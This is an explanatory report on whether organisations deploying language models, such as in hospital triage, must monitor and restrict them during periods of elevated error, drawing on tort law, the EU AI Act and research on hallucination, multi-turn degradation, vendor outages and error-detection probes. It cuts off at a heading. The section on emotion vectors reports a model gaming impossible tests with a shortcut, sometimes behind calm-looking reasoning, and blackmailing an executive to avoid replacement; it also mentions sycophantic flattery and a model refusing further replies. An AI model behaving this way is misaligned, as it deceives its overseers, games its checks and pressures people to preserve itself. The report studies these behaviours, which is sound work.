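# Whether Deployers Must Monitor and Restrict AI Systems in Degraded States

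## What do "deployer", "duty of care" and "degraded state" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and then produces text in reply to what someone types. Hospitals, law firms, banks and public offices use such models for high-stakes work, in which one wrong output can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or livelihood, or large financial loss. These systems are normally tested before use, but a system that passed its tests may still have periods when it makes more mistakes than the tests showed. The question is whether the organisation using the system must watch for such periods and limit the system while they last. It falls partly under computer science and partly under the law of accidents, which use different vocabularies.

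### The hospital and its supplier

A hospital might rent a language model to help with triage, which means sorting emergency patients by urgency. A receptionist types in what the patient reports, the model returns an urgency rating and a brief explanation, and a triage nurse uses the rating to decide who goes in next. The company that trained the model, or that built the triage system on top of it, is the developer. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The receptionist and the nurse are the end users. The patient doesn't use the system but is the one harmed if the model rates a bleed inside the skull as a headache.

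The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes deployers from developers in much the same way, though it calls the developer the "provider". The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in private, non-professional use. The nurse works under the hospital's authority, so the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that commissions a triage system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. English lawyers often say "user" where the AI Act says "deployer". For example, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) takes its list of actors from the UK's Legal Statement on AI harms, and the list includes "users" and "affected third parties" but not deployers.

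Triage is a high-stakes use of AI. *Essential Services*, a set of draft examples from the European Commission, classes systems that prioritise emergency patients without clinical assessment as high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems do not yet bind the hospital. The compliance vendor Validaitor says they will apply to emergency triage from 2 December 2027.

### Errors that are always present

A model hallucinates when it produces false statements that sound right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In triage, a model might summarize a patient's answers and include a blood-thinning drug the patient never mentioned.

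Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people that has nothing to do with the task. A model that rated the same chest pain as less urgent in women than in men would be biased. Automation bias is a failing in people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. It makes the other errors worse, because a nurse who has stopped questioning the model's ratings will not catch the bad ones.

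Language models always make some errors, and Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, according to how probable the model makes them. The researchers prove that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the classifier has little basis for telling valid statements from invalid ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them learns to guess.

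*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes a stronger claim to Xu and colleagues, a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. A program that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be useless at a triage desk. If the proof holds for useful systems, no hospital could meet a legal duty to prevent every hallucination, which is a more demanding duty than one about degraded states.

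### What makes a state degraded

A degraded state is a temporary condition of a running system in which errors, bias or rule-breaking are materially more likely than at baseline. The baseline is the error rate measured under the conditions in which the system was tested and approved. Rule-breaking includes skipping required steps, such as issuing a rating without asking the questions in the hospital's protocol.

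A degraded state differs from ordinary unreliability. Suppose that in testing the model rated 2 of every 100 urgent patients too low. If it continues at that rate, the system is not in a degraded state, although each mistake may be disastrous for the patient. If the rate rises to 8 in 100 under certain conditions, the system is then degraded, even though it still rates 92 of every 100 urgent patients correctly. The hospital cannot tell from a single rating, right or wrong, which situation it is in.

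Averages can hide the problem too. If one urgent patient in twenty arrives while the system is degraded, the overall rate of bad ratings rises only from 2 to 2.3 in 100, and someone reading a monthly report might well put that down to chance. About one in six of all the bad ratings would then come from the degraded periods, and watching for degraded states would not have prevented the rest. Bias is even harder to see in an overall figure, because the error rate for a small group of patients can climb steeply while the overall rate barely changes.

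The definition sets no fixed threshold for "materially", and a rise in errors that would be acceptable in a tool for drafting letters could be intolerable in triage. The definition also excludes a system that always performs badly, because its baseline is already poor. The baseline applies only to the conditions of the test. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as consistent performance "under the conditions for which it was designed", and a hospital that tested the model only on adults has no baseline for children. A hospital that never measured or obtained an error rate has no baseline for any patients.

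Degraded states have three suspected sources:

- What a conversation contains. A patient may be terrified or abusive, or may press the model again and again for a different answer.
- How long the conversation runs. Staff might keep one session open through a whole night shift, so that the text the model has to process grows with every patient.
- A faulty update or service. The developer may replace the model overnight with a version that handles triage worse, or a link to patients' records may fail and leave the model to work without them.

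Experiments are needed to show how much each of these raises the error rate. They also differ in how many patients they affect and in who controls them. Problems caused by the content or length of a conversation normally stay within that conversation, and the hospital can end it. A bad update affects every patient at once, and the hospital may not know that the developer has made one.

### Two meanings of "internal state"

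The phrase "internal state" often appears in discussions of this subject, and it has two meanings. One is the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Every model has them, whether it is working well or badly. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property, such as a likely error, from these numbers. Using a probe requires access to the numbers. The developer has that access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numerical values learned in training) the developer has published for download. A hospital that rents its model over the internet ordinarily receives only text.

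The other meaning is an outward condition of the system. For example, the session has been open for nine hours, the version number changed last night, or nurses have overruled a third of the ratings since midnight. The hospital can record all of these without looking inside the model, though it may depend on the developer to report the version.

A legal duty could apply to either meaning. A hospital that rents its model could comply with a duty to act on hidden states only with the developer's help. It could comply with a duty to act on outward conditions on its own, but that duty would be less precise, since a nine-hour session is at most a sign of trouble and the model may be working well. A sentence such as "the deployer must monitor the model's internal state" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which meaning is intended.

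Neither meaning implies that the model feels anything. The confusion arises because some of the research uses the language of emotion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, including desperation, in one of them and found that changing the representations changed the model's behaviour. It called the result "functional emotions". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of that work, notes that the researchers left consciousness aside, and Anthropic itself allows that models may not feel emotions as humans do. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cautions that a model can represent fear while attributing it to the user. When a frightened patient describes chest pain at the triage desk, the model would be expected to represent fear simply because the patient is afraid. The hospital's duty depends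 on whether the ratings get worse.

### Negligence, strict liability and statutory duty

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. It is the first element of negligence, the branch of law under which people must pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, list the elements as duty, breach, causation and injury. They found this four-part account in every US state, with perhaps two exceptions. English law uses much the same elements, and in both systems the harm must also be of a foreseeable kind.

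*Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a UK Supreme Court case that did not involve a computer, illustrates the elements. The claimant, a 26-year-old man, went to a London emergency department after an attacker struck him on the head. The receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, but a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home within the hour, and suffered permanent brain damage.

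Those who run an emergency department owe a *duty of care* to people who come in with an illness or injury, even before treatment starts. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital trust itself owes this duty, and that it made no difference whether misleading information came from medical or clerical staff.

*Breach* means falling short of the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. Here the standard was that of an averagely competent and well-informed emergency receptionist. The lower court had treated the pressure on emergency departments as a reason to find no duty at all. The Supreme Court instead considered that pressure when deciding whether the duty was breached. Pressure can excuse a good deal at that stage, but it did not excuse the conduct in this case.

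On causation, the trial judge found that if the man had been told the correct waiting time, he would have stayed, collapsed in the hospital, had his operation sooner and made a nearly full recovery.

*Foreseeable loss.* It was reasonably foreseeable that someone who expects to wait five hours may leave, and may come to harm.

If a language model replaced the receptionist, the argument would probably centre on breach (whether a reasonable hospital would have noticed that the model was in a degraded state) and causation (whether noticing would have helped this patient). In the invented figures, nurses working by hand rate 3 urgent patients in 100 too low, and the degraded model rates 8 too low. The nurses would therefore have caught at least five of every eight patients the model missed. That is above the 50 per cent likelihood that a claimant in the United States has to exceed to show causation,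 as Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, although a court may want more than an average before it decides about one patient. The same comparison would not show causation for a mistake made at the baseline rate of 2 in 100, because that rate is lower than the nurses'.

Under strict liability, an injured person must still prove harm and its cause, but need not prove breach, which means showing that someone was careless. The main example is liability for defective products, meaning those that lack the safety people are entitled to expect or have an unsafe design, manufacture or warning. Where liability is truly strict, a perfect record of monitoring is no defence, though monitoring may prevent the accident.

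A statutory duty is one a legislature writes down in advance, and breaking it can bring a penalty even when nobody gets hurt. The AI Act places such duties on deployers of high-risk systems. CPME (2025), which represents European doctors, summarises them as correct use, human oversight and monitoring of operation. Breaking a statutory duty can also help show a breach of the duty of care, because in the United States, as Choi notes, breach of a statute can sometimes serve as proof of unreasonable conduct.

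### Legal and moral duty

Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits no one. The driver may get a ticket but cannot be liable in negligence, because there is no injury. Most people would still say that the driver did wrong. Likewise, a hospital that knows its model is in a degraded state and leaves it running overnight cannot be liable in negligence if no patient is harmed, though most people would say it did wrong. Conversely, a company can be strictly liable even if it did everything anyone could ask. But the standard of care depends partly on how people should behave, as well as on how they usually do, so a moral argument about what hospitals owe their patients can become a legal argument about breach.

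### Monitoring and restricting

A duty to monitor and a duty to restrict are separate obligations. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which observes how a system behaves, from the function that decides whether it stays in use. Monitoring does little for patients if nobody can restrict the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends settling five things for each monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person with authority to decide. In the hospital, the assumption might be that the ratings are as good as they were in testing, and the signal might be the share of ratings that nurses overrule each hour. If that share rises above, say, 15 per cent, the ratings disappear from the screen before the next patient, and the nurse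 in charge decides when they come back. Until then, the nurses use the fallback, which is sorting patients by hand.

A hospital can also restrict an AI system without monitoring it. For example, it could limit the risk from long conversations by closing every session after an hour, whether or not anything seems wrong. A hospital that monitors the system but fails to restrict it may be worse off in court than if it had never monitored it, because its own records will show what it knew.

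Restricting a model can endanger patients in a way that monitoring it mostly doesn't, because patients then depend on the fallback. If nurses rate 3 in 100 urgent patients too low and the degraded model rates 8 in 100 too low, switching the model off protects patients. But at four in the morning, with two nurses on duty and forty people waiting, nurses sorting by hand might rate 12 in 100 too low, and the degraded model would then be safer.

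## Do language models enter states in which they make more errors?

Language models do enter states in which they make more errors, though the evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others. Developers have admitted to service faults that made their models worse for days or weeks. Researchers have measured large drops in accuracy when a user supplies the facts of a task one message at a time, as a patient at a triage desk might. The evidence that distressing content causes errors is weaker. Frightening or hostile messages change what some models write, but the main experiments on them mostly did not measure errors.

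### Frightening and hostile messages

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, an early test of this, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave twelve models an anxiety questionnaire written for people. They kept the six whose answers stayed stable when the questions were reworded and the options reordered. They then tested these six for social bias, putting about 100 words of text before each question. Some texts described something frightening and others stated neutral facts. One question described a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and asked which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The description didn't include the answer, so naming either of them counted as biased.

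The more anxious a text made a model's questionnaire answers, the more biased its other answers tended to be. However, much of the increase in bias seems to have come from adding any text at all before the question. In a regression that controlled for the questionnaire score, frightening texts raised the log-odds of a biased answer by 0.62 compared with no added text, and neutral texts raised them by 0.71. Both roughly doubled the odds, and the two effects did not differ significantly. The link with anxiety scores was also missing in GPT-4 and Claude-1, which were less than half as biased as the other models. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data accidentally included the bias test, so GPT-4's low bias may partly reflect memorization. All six models date from 2023 or earlier.

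The figures for GPT-4's "anxiety" come from *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025), which used a different questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. With no added text, GPT-4 scored 30.8, which in a person would count as little or no anxiety. After first-person stories of trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush, its average score rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. Adding a relaxation exercise after the story lowered the average to 44.4, still about 44% higher than at the start.

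These scores come from GPT-4's questionnaire answers about itself, which may or may not reveal anything about how it works. The researchers did not ask GPT-4 to make clinical decisions, and they list medical decision-making among the things to test next. They sent each of the 20 questions as a separate request with the story included, so GPT-4 carried nothing over from one question to the next. The supposed state therefore came entirely from the text in the input, and without the story GPT-4 would presumably have scored about 30 again.

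*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) more recently tested the effect of hostility on nine models. The study gave them tasks and rejected every answer, for up to eight turns (a turn is one message and the reply to it). Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Another language model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn puzzles, more than 70 per cent of conversations with a version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, contained strong negative emotion, meaning a score of 5 or more. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Google's Gemini models also showed distress. For Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo, the share of conversations with strong negative emotion was below 1 per cent.

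The difference seems to come from the later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that stage, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo wrote distressed text at similar rates. Afterwards, Gemma wrote it more often and the other two less often. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to favour calm replies over frustrated ones, using 280 pairs that each contained one of both kinds in response to the same puzzle. Across all their evaluations, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, science or reasoning.

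The retraining was better at preventing these episodes than at ending them. When the researchers had the retrained model continue a partly written, extremely distressed reply, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more, and none of the models they tried recovered reliably. A hospital whose triage model had begun replying this way would do better to end the conversation than to try to calm the model.

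Like the questionnaires, though, the experiment doesn't show whether the models made more errors, because the researchers scored frustration and not accuracy. A few refusals came closest to failures of the task itself. In one, a Gemini model said it would stop responding to messages that called it wrong. If a model at a triage desk refused to continue halfway through an assessment, that would be a failure whatever the cause.

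### Emotion patterns inside Claude

A model that writes distressed text might be imitating a distressed person, with no effect on how well it works. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examined the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see whether something behind the wording affects behaviour. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its hidden states, and picked out the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. A vector is a list of numbers, so researchers can add it to the hidden states or subtract it.

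In one check, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who said they had taken Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose towards a lethal amount, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. This looks like a model working properly, since a dangerous overdose calls for a different answer from a normal dose, and a triage model whose "afraid" vector never rose might be more worrying.

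The researchers tested whether the patterns affect behaviour by steering, which means turning a vector up or down while the model is running. If the behaviour changes, the pattern is helping to produce it. The test closest to cutting corners used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct program could. All the lists in the automatic tests shared a mathematical property, and the model eventually wrote a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. The "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and subsided once the shortcut had passed. Across a set of similar tasks, turning "desperate" up increased cheating and turning "calm" up reduced it.

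The model's tone did not always reveal that it was cheating. Turning "calm" down made the model cheat more and produce outbursts in capital letters. Turning "desperate" up increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Someone monitoring for agitated language would have missed the cheating in those cases.

A second test cast the model as a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced by another system and had the means to blackmail the executive responsible. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* reports that the model resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time without steering, 72 per cent with "desperate" turned up and "calm" turned down, and never with the steering reversed. This was an early, unreleased version of the model, and Anthropic says that the released one rarely behaves this way. Researchers also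 produced the 72 per cent rate by raising the pattern artificially, so it shows that the pattern can cause bad behaviour, but not how often ordinary work would raise it that far. In the programming tasks, at least, "desperate" rose without any steering.

Anthropic's results also count against the idea that a model falls into a lasting bad mood. The vectors are mainly "local", meaning that they reflect whatever emotion matters for the text the model is producing or about to produce. While the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's when the story ends. Nothing in these results suggests that a model would carry a terrible night into a new session with a new patient, as a person would. If the hospital keeps one session open all night, however, the earlier patients' words remain in the input and might bring the pattern back.

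In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross object to calling any of this emotion. They argue that human emotions interpret situations flexibly and reorganise how a person thinks, and that Claude's vectors do the first only in part and the second hardly at all. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain studies have not found one reliable signature for each emotion. A fixed "fear" vector therefore looks to them more like a learned concept of fear than like fear. Emotions also narrow a person's attention and speed up decisions, and these changes last for a while. They point out that the structure of Claude's computation is the same whichever vectors are active, and that the vectors affect its output in the same way as any other feature of the text.

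Goldenberg and Gross's criticism does not undermine the steering results. If they are right that the patterns work like any other feature of the text, that is another reason to expect the additional errors to stop when the text is removed.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

Patients usually give their history over several messages. Someone mentions chest pain first, then when it started, and only later the blood-thinning tablets. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how receiving information gradually affects a model's accuracy. The researchers took 600 test instructions, covering programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of documents, and split each one into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In one condition,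 the model received the whole problem at once. In the other, a simulated user opened with a vague question and then revealed at most one fact per message.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when models received tasks in pieces rather than whole. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, got about 8 per cent of the arithmetic problems wrong when it received them whole and 29 per cent wrong when they came in pieces. Errors rose by a similar proportion in the invented triage example, from 2 to 8 in 100. Splitting the tasks did little harm by itself, since models kept 95 per cent of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a bulleted list.

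The models' performance declined mainly because they became less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. When instructions came piecemeal instead of all at once, scores in the best runs fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Turning down the setting that controls randomness did not solve the problem. A hospital that gets good results in a few sample conversations therefore still knows little about how the next one will go.

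Laban and colleagues trace these errors to models answering too soon. The models assumed facts they had not yet been given, proposed a full solution, and kept relying on it after later messages contradicted it. A triage model, for example, might settle on indigestion after the second message and treat everything in later messages as minor detail.

Some newer models do better, but they still have the problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on five models, scoring them from 0 to 1. Scores dropped by 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for xAI's Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The drop was 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop, so a hospital cannot use an ordinary performance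 ranking to find the model whose scores drop least. Scores for database queries and software commands fell in every model, while summaries were affected least.

To test whether a model's own earlier replies lead it into errors, Li and colleagues replaced each one with the single word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failed conversations but introduced errors into 195 of 1,329 successful ones. The average gain over all tasks was only 0.027, with a large improvement on software commands and a decline on programming. Some of the changes in individual answers were due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 selected edits of single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Clearing the model's replies is therefore a poor automatic remedy, because a deployer would not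 know which conversations it was making worse.

Repeating the facts works a little better. In a smaller trial with GPT-4o, Laban and colleagues had the user restate everything said so far in each new message, which raised the average score on four tasks from 59 to 65. One full restatement at the end raised it to 77. The model scored 93 when it had the complete instruction from the start. These results suggest a triage system that gathers the patient's answers first and then passes them to the model as one complete case, with no rating before then.

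The length of the conversation does not explain these results. When the researchers split the same instructions into two to eight pieces, two pieces were enough to cause the errors, and more pieces made little difference. Closing every session after an hour would not prevent an error that can appear in the second message. Neither experiment tested a session left open for a whole shift, so the risk from sessions that long remains plausible but unmeasured.

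"Degraded" may also be the wrong name for the problem. If the hospital tested its model on complete written cases, its baseline comes from a situation that seldom occurs at the desk, and nearly every live conversation would count as degraded. In that case the hospital needs to test the model on cases that arrive in pieces and decide whether that error rate is acceptable, because monitoring is the wrong remedy for an unrepresentative baseline.

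OpenAI's own statements suggest that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a news story about a lawsuit over a teenager's death, quotes the company's admission in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. The company did not say how often this happens. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced changes meant to help the system respond when risk builds up over time, so the company was still working on the problem then.

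### Faulty updates and service bugs

Developers have also accidentally degraded models that paying customers were using, so these cases don't need to be simulated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the other three.

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI update made GPT-4o too eager to please | From 25 April; rollback began on 28 April | ChatGPT users; OpenAI gave no share |
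| Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting put stray characters and syntax errors into Claude's output | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

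The OpenAI fault was brief but may have affected many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, though not all of them necessarily used the faulty version. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In triage, a model with that fault might agree with a patient who insists that their chest pain is nothing.

The server fault at Anthropic lasted longer and was harder to see. At first it affected under 1 per cent of requests to one model. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much worse, and at the peak two days later it affected about one request in six. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one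 message sent to the wrong kind of server. The rate peaked at 0.18 per cent for customers who rented the same model through Amazon and stayed below 0.0004 per cent for those who used Google's cloud, so two hospitals using the same model could have been affected to very different degrees.

Anthropic acknowledges that it was slow to recognize the problem. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints resembled the usual ones, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. At the early rate of misdirected requests, the overall error rate would have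 risen by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every one of those requests had produced a bad answer.

Anthropic's postmortem is good evidence that a degraded state can last for weeks in a leading developer's service. But Anthropic did not say how much worse the answers to the affected requests were, so the postmortem is poor evidence of how many extra mistakes such a state causes.

### Good ranking, bad threshold

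A model can also give patients bad advice without getting worse at medicine. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on written medical cases. It recognised only about 48 per cent of the emergencies, and told some patients with conditions such as impending respiratory failure to see someone within a day or two. To find out why, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same cases to ask several models two separate questions about each patient, namely how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do.

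The models were very good at telling emergencies from non-emergencies. Given a random case of each, they would assign the higher probability of an emergency to the correct case between 95 and 99 per cent of the time. This includes GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. The models differed in how probable an emergency had to be before they sent the patient to hospital.

That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm from missing an emergency, U the harm from an unnecessary referral, and p the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × U, that is, when p is greater than U ÷ (U + M). If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. A patient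 with a 12 per cent chance of an emergency would go to hospital under the first threshold but stay at home under the second.

Nobody had told the models which rule to use, and their default thresholds varied from one model to another and with the amount of reasoning done before answering. If the developer changed the model or cut its reasoning time, the triage system could start sending more emergency patients home while scoring as well as ever on a test of medical knowledge. The 48 per cent figure describes how the product ordinarily behaved in that test, so it reflects a bad baseline rather than a degraded state.

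Telling models which errors are more serious can help them avoid those errors. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. But the smallest models changed little when they answered without reasoning first, and the Claude models shifted in the right direction but not far enough.

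The threshold does not fully explain why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. At the same low rate of false alarms, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught more of them. The researchers could not query the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or settings.

### From the laboratory to the triage desk

None of these experiments counted errors in a hospital, law firm or bank while people were relying on the output. The multi-turn results probably carry over best to these settings, because they appear in every model tested and persist in models from 2026. Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, since their simulated users stayed on topic and always supplied enough information in the end. Real patients don't reliably do either. But the tasks were things like arithmetic and database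 queries, and the drop in performance varied too much between tasks to give an estimate for triage. A nurse who checks the triage ratings would also catch some of the extra mistakes.

The results on emotion carry over least well to other models. The link with bias comes from models that are years out of date, and the distress appeared in two of Google's model families and almost nowhere else. Training on a few hundred examples nearly removed it from one of them. An update can remove this kind of fault or reintroduce it, so a hospital that chose its model because it showed no distress in testing would need to test it again after each update.

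A hospital could run the missing experiment on past cases with known outcomes. It would write each case in several forms: complete and calm, frightened, padded with neutral text, split across messages, and placed at the end of a very long session. The neutral padding matters because it had as much effect as the frightening text in the bias experiment. Because results vary widely between runs, the hospital would have to run each version about ten times before comparing the error rates for each form. Computing costs should not be the obstacle, since Laban and colleagues put the cost of their 200,000 conversations at around $5,000.

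## Can a deployer tell when a system is in such a state?

A deployer has a good chance of detecting a fault that spoils a large share of a system's answers, but can rarely be sure that any one answer comes from a degraded state. The better monitors rank answers by risk fairly well, but because degraded states are uncommon, even a monitor that rarely flags ordinary answers by mistake can raise more false alarms than true ones.

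### What the deployer can see

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) sorts detection methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the text. Grey-box methods also use the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) as it generated the text. White-box methods read the model's hidden states.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use all three kinds of method. A hospital that rents its model can usually use only black-box methods, plus grey-box methods if the service supplies token probabilities.

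### Training a probe

To train a probe, a deployer needs the model's hidden states and a set of questions with known answers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, built one that estimates the risk of a wrong answer before the model has written any of it. They proceeded as follows:

1. They had the model answer each question ten times, and an automatic check marked every answer right or wrong. If three of the ten were wrong, the question's target was 0.3.
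2. They recorded the hidden states that the model computed while reading the question.
3. The probe took a weighted average of these numbers across the question's tokens and converted it into a risk between 0 and 1.
4. Training adjusted the probe, including the weight it gave each token, to bring its risks as close as possible to the targets.
5. They tested the finished probe on questions it had not seen.

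Researchers trained earlier probes of this kind on one answer per question, so a question that the model gets right six times in ten would count as either right or wrong, depending on which answer they used.

Researchers usually measure a monitor that flags likely wrong answers by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each alarm threshold, the curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers wrongly flagged. The AUROC equals the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

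Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probe scored between 0.59 and 0.86 across models and question types. It did best when the answer was a short phrase from a passage, and worst when the model had to combine several facts. In one of those harder tests, question length predicted errors slightly better than the probe did. Triage also requires combining facts, so the lower scores may be more relevant to a hospital. Probes that also used the finished answer did better on the harder questions, but a warning before the answer lets the hospital send the case straight to a nurse.

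A probe may also fail on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used a simpler method. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. This gave an AUROC of 0.693 for spotting wrong answers, against 0.578 for the model's own token probabilities. However, the direction from school science questions did not work on questions that invite popular misconceptions. A hospital would therefore need its own labelled triage cases.

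The hospital would also need to retrain the probe whenever the model changed, because a new version computes different hidden states. A probe fitted to the old version might fail right after a bad update, when the hospital would need it most.

### Do hidden states add anything?

Even if a detector that uses hidden states has a high AUROC, a deployer might do as well with evidence that is easier to obtain. Li, Ma and Wang tested this on two small open-weight models. They first built a strong detector without hidden states, using the question, the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. Then they added the hidden states and measured how much the detector improved.

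In one task, the models had to give the catalogue code for a described hacking technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that did not exist. A detector using only hidden states had an AUROC of 0.94 for one model and 0.91 for the other. The detector without hidden states already scored 0.99 and 0.97, and adding them raised its AUROC by at most about 0.004. The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, at 0.039 for the Llama model (from 0.769 to 0.808).

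The first task was easy for the output-based detector, since the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one model. Anyone with the catalogue could have looked up the code. When a model's summary lists a blood-thinning drug, a hospital can do the same kind of check by searching the patient's typed answers for that drug.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the question, such as its subject and difficulty, a difference within the noise. The paper suggests that this is because an answer's truth depends on the world, and the model need not represent it at all. The choice between refusing and making something up, by contrast, happens inside the model, so its hidden states must carry some trace of it. A triage model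 that has learned a false rule about chest pain may therefore apply it without any internal sign of trouble.

These results come from small models, and the strong detector used information that many deployers lack. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the token probabilities and repeated answers, hidden states contributed more to detection, although overall accuracy fell. Hidden states would therefore be most useful to a hospital with little other evidence, but such a hospital usually rents its model and cannot read them.

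### Using a second model as an observer

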